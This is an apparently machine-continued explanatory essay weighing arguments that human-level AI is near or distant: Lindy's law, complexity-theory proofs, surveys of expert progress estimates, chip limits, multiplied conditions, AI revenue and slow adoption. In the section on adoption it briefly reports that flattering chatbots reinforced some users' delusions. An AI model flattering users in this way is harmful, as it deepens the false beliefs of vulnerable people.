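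Computer use looks like a gap that training can close. Amodei recalled in February that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of work with ordinary software, had risen from around 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. A forecaster can extend a trend like that, though the last few per cent may be harder than the rest.

More training can still take a long time. Patel's December essay cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much compute for a gain comparable to that of a new generation of GPT. If compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. AI's progress in 2026 suggests that developers found ways to improve their models with less compute, but they may not keep finding them.

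For a discovery there is no such trend, so Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. It assumes that a state of affairs will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last comparable discovery came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one takes more than another *t* years is

*a* / (*a* + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 9/18, or 50%, chance that an equally important idea will take more than another nine years to arrive, and a 25% chance that one will arrive within three years. Alexander applies the rule to transformers and deep learning. The table adds two other advances from his list of landmarks.

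| The missing idea is as important as | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| The transformer (2017) | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

The rule is crude, and the choice of precedent moves the median by 57 years. Nobody knows how large the missing idea is until someone has found it. If human-equivalent AI requires two discoveries as important as the transformer rather than one, and people search for both independently and at the same time, the median wait rises from nine years to about 22.

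Alexander thinks the rule's dates are, if anything, too late, because the number of AI researchers is growing and AI is beginning to help them. Companies also now have the computers to scale up a new idea faster than they did the transformer, which came five years before ChatGPT. He mainly concludes that the need for a new idea is no reason to rule out an early date, because even an idea as important as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

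But the list of missing abilities may be incomplete. Patel wrote in December that AI could now understand things generally, learn from examples in its context, and reason, each of which had once seemed enough for AGI. He expected AI to have made good progress on continual learning by 2030, and expected people to then notice something else it lacked.

### Can AI learn human-like cognition from data at all?

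Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no amount of progress in machine learning will make this feasible. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her program, which must not exceed a set length, receives a situation and has to choose a behaviour that a person might show in it. It only has to choose suitable behaviours noticeably more often than chance, which is 20% if two of ten possible behaviours are suitable.

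The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable:

1. The hard problem starts with a source of examples, each a string of bits with the label 0 or 1. Either some short program gives the right label every time, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Earlier work had proved this problem NP-hard, meaning that a fast solution would give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are quick to check.
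2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the suitable behaviour, and let her method learn from the examples.
3. Test her program on new examples. If it clearly beats guessing, a short program exists that fits them all. If it doesn't, there is no such program.
4. Ingenia's method has now solved the hard problem quickly. Since almost all computer scientists think that impossible, she cannot have such a method.

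"Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the situation. If it grows faster, van Rooij and colleagues argue, the time needed soon becomes astronomical for situations as complex as those people deal with. They conclude that any systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" of human cognition.

The proof assumes that the hard problem is intractable, which few experts would dispute. It also assumes that Ingenia's method has to work for every possible source of examples, which Michael Guerzhoy challenges in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Ingenia wants to imitate people, so the method only needs to work for one source, human behaviour. The strings and labels in step 2 may encode a puzzle unlike anything people do. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn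 from every possible source, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

Recognising cats in photographs would be just as intractable if the labels could follow any rule. Networks learn the task because real photographs have regular patterns and the networks are good at picking up such patterns. Guerzhoy calls this an inductive bias, and points out that a repaired proof would have to account for the biases of particular learning systems.

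Language models are evidence for Guerzhoy's view. They predict the next word that a person writes far more often than chance, and the theorem requires only that Ingenia beat chance. Their success doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the hardest possible sources and ever larger situations, but it suggests that much of human behaviour is not among the hard cases. To show that the rest is among them, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and Guerzhoy considers the lack of one a basic obstacle to repairing the proof.

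## What are the arguments that the intelligence revolution is distant?

People who expect a long wait argue that AI has come only a small part of the way, that chips are reaching their limits, that too many conditions must all hold, that AI earns too little, or that people adopt new technology slowly. Slow progress and chip limits are reasons to think machines will lack human abilities for a long time, while slow adoption is a reason to think society will change slowly even if machines have those abilities. The arguments from many conditions and from earnings combine both kinds of reason. Later events have most weakened the argument from slow progress. The argument from slow adoption has held up better, but it hardly applies to AI companies that use AI in their own research.

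### Has AI covered only a small part of the distance?

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, looked back on a 2012 conference and guessed that work on probability in AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. Colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. His argument assumes that a typical field has covered about that fraction of the distance and will continue at the same speed. A field that covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years would take 20/*f* years to cover all of it. At 5%, that is 400 years, with 380 still to go.

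Over the next five years, Hanson asked experts in other fields the same question. He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they would not just pick areas where AI had done well.

| Field | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
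| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | None |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted about 15 estimates of past progress towards human-level AI (HLAI) into arrival dates, and the median was 372 years after 2020. An estimate from 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in the previous 20 years gives exactly this figure. At that rate the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 28 had passed by 2020.

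AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey, and 107 usable answers gave a median wait of only 36 years from 2020. Part of the difference comes from experience, since Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight people with that much experience implied a wait of 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24.

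Newcomers may exaggerate the progress made since they arrived. But veterans would also give longer dates than newcomers if progress had sped up, because the average rate they have seen includes the slow early years. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their field was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson.

The forecast depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field had covered 5% of the distance in the twenty years to 2012. At constant speed, it would cover the rest by 2392. If its speed doubles every twenty years, it gets there in about 2080. If its speed doubles every ten years, the date is about 2051, and if every five years, 2033.

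People usually expect AI progress to accelerate because resources are growing. There are far more AI researchers than in 2012, and developers have lately increased training compute about fourfold a year. Hanson reasonably replies that resources were growing before 2012 too, and most of the people he asked had seen no acceleration. If each step is harder than the last, a field may need ever more people and computers to maintain the same rate of progress. We therefore need evidence to determine whether growing resources produce faster progress.

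AI's language ability has clearly improved faster than implied by the estimates of Cardie and Kautz, which put human-level ability in 2093 and 2196 respectively. If progress had followed a straight line from Cardie's estimate, AI would have been only about 30% of the way there by 2025. That year, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test and GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, although these results don't cover everything people do with language. Kautz had noticed the field speeding up in the five years before his estimate, but the calculation leaves this out. Dollar had also noticed acceleration in robotics, where machines are still much further behind.

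Language models also got better at analogies and at using knowledge, with little help from the research fields devoted to those problems. An expert can correctly report that a field is moving slowly but miss that people in another field are about to solve its problems.

The percentages are unreliable. Rossi and Faltings worked on closely related problems, yet one thought the field had covered a tenth of the distance to human level in twenty years and the other thought machines had been better than people all along. They evidently meant different things by "human-level". AI Impacts dated human-level AI by when the median field would reach it. If every field has to reach it, Dollar's answer alone delays the date by about two thousand years.

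Hanson's later median of about 2150 is still far off, but 242 years earlier than the extrapolation from his survey.

### Are chips running out of improvements?

Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods that let large models run on small computers. In December 2025 Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, made an argument from hardware:

1. Each equal step in AI's ability takes several times as much compute as the one before.
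2. Chips used to improve exponentially, so each step cost developers about the same.
3. Chips no longer improve much in performance per dollar.
4. Each further step will therefore cost several times as much as the last, and developers will be unable to pay for more than another year or two of such growth.

The third premise depends on how a chip's time is divided between fetching numbers from memory and doing arithmetic on them. Fetching takes longer the further away the numbers are, which is why the small memory next to a processor's core is much faster than the larger memories around it, although all of them use the same technology. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than they speed up memory. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but reads only about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to use each byte about 300 times to avoid waiting for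 data. A chip that did arithmetic ten times faster with the same memory would mostly spend more time waiting.

Dettmers argues that chip performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains have come from features engineers can add only once, such as lower precision. AI chips went from storing each number in 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, and each halving roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 1, and Dettmers's research suggests that below 4 bits the loss in quality already outweighs the gain. He also thinks the transformer is close to the best design that physics allows, so a better one will not make up for stagnant chips.

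These claims are compatible with Wiblin's estimate that compute has become about 30% cheaper every year for a decade, because Dettmers accepts the past gains and denies only that more will follow. If he is right, forecasts based on compute should be much later. In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, freezing chip prices at their 2020 level moves the date from 2049 to 2078.

Dan Fu replied within a week. He is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president of Together AI, which runs AI models for customers. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can do, and chips that run finished models often use less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest. Fu adds that models lag behind hardware, because those in use in 2025 had been trained on older chips, and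 developers had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

Fu's first point gives developers limited room for improvement. Raising chip utilization in training from 20% to the maximum of 100% would be a fivefold gain, equal to about fourteen months of growth if training compute grows fourfold a year. The possible gain is larger for running models, perhaps twentyfold where utilization is now 5%. Neither gain can be repeated, so Fu has shown only that the limit is further away than Dettmers thought.

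A better reply is that a limit on chips matters only if today's chips fall short of what human-equivalent AI needs. Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match a brain, and hardware that fast now costs roughly $12,000. Dettmers believes that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a baby with a larger brain, but developers can connect a data centre to a power station. The brain also shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on 20 watts, so the slow improvement of one kind of chip is a reason to expect a delay, but not to conclude that human-equivalent AI will never arrive.

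Dettmers also relies on a broad definition of AGI, which he says must be able to do physical work. He expects robots to have little effect outside factories because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Someone who defines AGI as AI that can do any job at a computer could agree with him about robots and still expect AGI soon.

So far AI has not slowed down. He wrote that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, after which models would not improve meaningfully, but in 2026 the time horizons METR measures kept growing fast and Anthropic's progress sped up. However, his deadline for the end of scaling runs through 2027, and developers could keep progress going for a while by spending more.

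When the two men debated on The MAD Podcast in January 2026 (*The End of GPU Scaling?*, 2026), they still disagreed about hardware, but both thought that AI's impact would come from people finding good uses for it. Fu said that agents were already good enough to help write the low-level programs that run on AI chips, work that he considers among the hardest in the field. Dettmers is sceptical about AGI but still thinks AI is useful. He had by then used coding agents for eight months, and he wrote that month that agents should write more than 90% of all code and text.

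### Must ten things all go right?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, listed ten conditions for "transformative AGI" by 2043. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of human labor. They estimated the chance of each condition, assuming the earlier ones had been met. The last column gives the running product of these chances.

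| Condition | Chance | All conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
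| War does not stop it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not stop it | 95% | 0.4% |

The multiplication is right, and none of the ten figures looks absurd. Leaving out wars, pandemics, regulation and the other possible disruptions would raise the result to only 1.1%. The three conditions about algorithms, learning and running costs reduce the chance to about 4% before the conditions about robots and chip factories are applied.

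Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities will probably give a small number. Their estimates give the same result as ten probabilities of 58%. Ten of 79% would give 10%, and ten of 93% would give about an even chance. Small errors in the same direction also build up. If the odds of meeting each condition are twice what they estimated, so that a 60% chance becomes 75% and a 16% chance becomes 28%, the result rises eightfold, to 3.3%.

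Multiplying the chances of several conditions understates the chance that all of them hold if the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of five conditions has a 90% chance of holding if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Each condition then has a 60% chance overall. Someone who treats them as independent multiplies the five 60% chances and gets 8%. The right answer is about 30%, almost all of it from the case where AI is easy (0.5 × 0.9⁵).

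Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided that mistake in principle, since each of their estimates assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. For example, they raised their estimate because they expected chip factories to be built much faster in a world on its way to AGI. This method works when done correctly. In the two-world example, the successive chances are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, because each success makes it more likely that AI is easy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first five estimates are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. The later conditions might just be harder, but forecasters also struggle to imagine fully how different the world would be if researchers had already invented the algorithms for AGI.

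A critic commenting on their essay made the related objection that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for cheap chips, for example, and AI that automated research could help develop robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the true answer is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that their estimates allowed for such effects and that they fully expected AI to be better than brains at many things.

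The two also disagreed about how quickly AI systems could learn. The critic argued that tens of thousands of copies of a system could practise at once, and that even ten thousand one-hour attempts made one after another would take only about a year. Sanders answered with self-driving cars, which had learned more slowly than teenagers despite enormous investment. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself because it can simulate the board perfectly. It cannot simulate traffic nearly as well, so companies had to send out fleets of real cars with people to supervise them. Both have a point, because the difficulty depends on the job. Software research is easier to simulate than driving, while teaching children to swim, one of Sanders's examples, is harder.

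The lowest of the ten figures, 16% for running costs, looks the hardest to defend. If chips that provide 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cost $12,000 and run continuously for five years, that compute costs about 27 cents an hour, not counting electricity and buildings. Even 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, would cost about $27 an hour in 2026. If prices fell by 30% a year until 2043, $25 an hour would buy about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Someone who gives this condition a 16% chance must think that AGI will probably need far more compute than a brain, or that prices will stop falling.

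AI may use compute wastefully. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost $171 per game, or about $500 for each hour that a person would need. That is twenty times too expensive, but if the cost fell 30% a year, it would reach $25 an hour in about eight and a half years, well before 2043.

Changing that one figure from 16% to 80% raises the final estimate only to 2%. Raising the figures for learning and chip production to 80% as well gives 7%. Their conclusion that transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely therefore holds even with considerable disagreement about the individual figures, provided that one accepts the list of conditions and the very high target, but their claim that the chance is below 1% does not hold under these changes.

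In a later comment, Sanders said that the odds of AGI by 2043 are "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI. He recalled that the paper had also put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, and guessed about 3% for 2053. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2098, so their estimates for the whole century are not far from his, but they differ over the near future. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037, which is 25 times the chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043.

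### Is AI earning enough?

In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, expected that AI would be able to do all work that people can do remotely in about twenty years. Most of his colleagues expected it sooner. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) objected that people who predict AGI within a few years extrapolate from their sense of how impressive AI is, although nobody knows how impressive it has to be to do every remote job. He preferred to extrapolate from revenue, because customers pay for what AI can do for them.

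He first estimated how much revenue full automation would bring. About 60% of the American economy's output goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, which would put the worldwide figure at around $30 trillion. He reduced it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then used the sales of Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the industry, to measure how far AI had come. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

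Erdil expected growth to slow before then, as it usually does in large industries. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his central forecast, the growth rate of AI revenue falls by 30% each time revenue doubles.

The size of this slowdown largely determines the date. The table assumes that revenue has to double seven more times and that the first doubling takes a year.

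| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years until revenue has doubled seven times |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (the same amount added every year) | 127 |

Erdil wrote that any slowdown would put full automation decades away. That is too strong, because in the example a 10% slowdown adds only three years. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, the wait is 26 years, but the final doubling takes more than eight of those, so the wait would be less than 18 years if $10 trillion were enough instead of $20 trillion. His argument depends on the 30% and the $20 trillion, and neither is much better than a guess.

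Erdil gives three reasons to doubt that better software, without more chips, could cause the faster growth that forecasters of an intelligence explosion expect. A researcher's job includes many messy tasks besides coding and reasoning, so automating it may be about as hard as automating remote work in general. Researchers also need computers for experiments and data from the real world, and a million automated researchers would have to wait for both. Finally, many important improvements in software work only on very large computers, so software may stop improving if the supply of chips stops growing.

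He did not consider these reasons conclusive. He put a 10% chance on algorithms improving ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He expected the economy to grow explosively at some point, but only after AI had taken over a large part of it and could help produce chips, power and everything else.

Erdil also expected a wait because the world had too little hardware. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that equals four million brains. Matching the brains of the world's eight billion people would take two thousand times as many chips, or eleven years of growth if the stock doubles every year. Erdil acknowledged that companies could use their limited chips to replace only the most productive workers. But he argued that AI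 had not yet worked that way, since it earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent, close to the world's average output per person.

Matthew Barnett, another researcher at Epoch AI, held one of the shortest forecasts in the group. He and Erdil compared views on an Epoch AI podcast in early 2025. Barnett agreed with more of Erdil's case than one would expect from their forecasts. He too thought that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work, rather than from what Dario Amodei had called a "country of geniuses in a data center". He had also seen an agent get stuck in loops on simple web pages, although a language model could easily have told it what to click. But he still expected world or American economic growth to exceed 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected this in about 35.

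Barnett's best challenge was about how Erdil had changed his mind. In November 2023, Erdil expected that AI would be able to do any remote job in 40 years, and by the time of the podcast he expected it to take 30. Barnett said that if new evidence keeps leading a forecaster to revise in the same direction, perhaps the forecaster should make the whole revision at once. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Erdil answered that he had not revised his forecast often enough to reveal a bias.

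He has revised it more often since. In November 2023, his median implied a date of about 2063. It implied 2055 on the podcast and 2045 in the April essay. In 2026, his median for full automation, which is at least as hard as automating remote work, was 2040. The date has moved 23 years earlier in about three years, so Barnett's question is harder to dismiss than when he asked it.

Revenue, Erdil's preferred evidence, has also grown faster than he expected. In 2023 he thought it might take a leading AI company ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year, and on the podcast he brought that forward to 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already within that range in May 2026. AI has also improved faster than he expected at agentic tasks, which are long tasks it must carry out by itself. Erdil had told Barnett that these abilities were improving nowhere near as fast as mathematical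 ability, and gave the example of an Anthropic model that took 72 hours to get through a cave in a Pokémon game. Eighteen months later, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of work with ordinary software.

His doubts about an explosion driven by software alone have held up better so far. His threshold was a tenfold speed-up with little growth in chips, but the AI Futures Project estimates a speed-up of only 1.7-fold, and the supply of chips has been growing fast. The experiments in which AI failed to invent a good training method by itself also fit his view that a researcher's job is hard to automate. However, his forecast covers a decade, and less than two years have passed.

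### Will people adopt AI slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are often grouped with the sceptics, but their argument is mainly about society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean its effects will be small. In the slides for a talk, Narayanan says that AI will transform society "over decades".

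They distinguish stages between a discovery and its effects, which a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates with the law. A company that trains a better language model has made an invention. Another company may turn the model into a tool for legal research, which is innovation. Law firms must then adopt the tool, which is diffusion. The argument is that AI transforms society only through diffusion, which depends on how fast people and institutions can change, and that nearly all progress so far has been invention. On this view, the transformation is decades away even if inventions arrive quickly.

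Dettmers's attempt to automate his own email shows how slow adoption can be even for an enthusiast. Over two months he spent more than 100 hours on a system that sorted his messages and drafted replies. He then timed himself, a practice he had learned in factory automation, and found he was faster without it. Writing a reply himself took about 30 seconds, while opening and reading an AI draft took 10 to 30 seconds and correcting it took up to a minute. The system could write emails well, but checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time it saved.

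Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict AI's effects from its abilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, notes that few people foresaw how many users would take chatbots as companions, or that flattering chatbots would reinforce some users' delusions. It also notes that the wave of AI manipulation many had predicted for elections did not arrive. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict when AI will gain an ability and still be wrong about its effects.

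In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but replies that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests one possible difference. When machines replaced muscle power in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is not clear where they would move if machines replaced brains too. The post interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to develop gradually into something like AGI over the next few decades. If that is right, he and Kapoor disagree with many forecasters more about how fast an intelligence revolution will happen and what to call it than about whether it will happen.

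These objections do little to weaken the claim about timing. AI companies' use of their own systems is a bigger problem for it. When Anthropic's researchers use a new Claude model to develop the next one, invention, innovation and diffusion all happen in one building within weeks, and no law firm or hospital has to change anything. If an intelligence explosion is possible, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it, and the resulting AI might be much easier to adopt because it could fit into an organisation as a new employee does. Hanson's factories that build factories would similarly avoid the delay.

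People have begun to test whether AI can fit in like that. Wiblin describes a real café and a real shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and a group of AI agents that organises live events. He calls the gap between tidy tasks and messy work like this one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. If the gap closes quickly, human managers will have less to reorganise before they can use AI, and AI could spread faster than electricity did.

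Even after AI is able to do a job, it will take time to be widely adopted. Rodney Brooks estimates that software takes at least about twenty years to spread. If he is right, AI that could do any job at a computer in 2028 would not be in general use until around 2048, and AI that reached that point in 2045 would not be until around 2065. Someone can therefore accept the earliest forecasts of what AI will be able to do and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about when most people's working lives will change.
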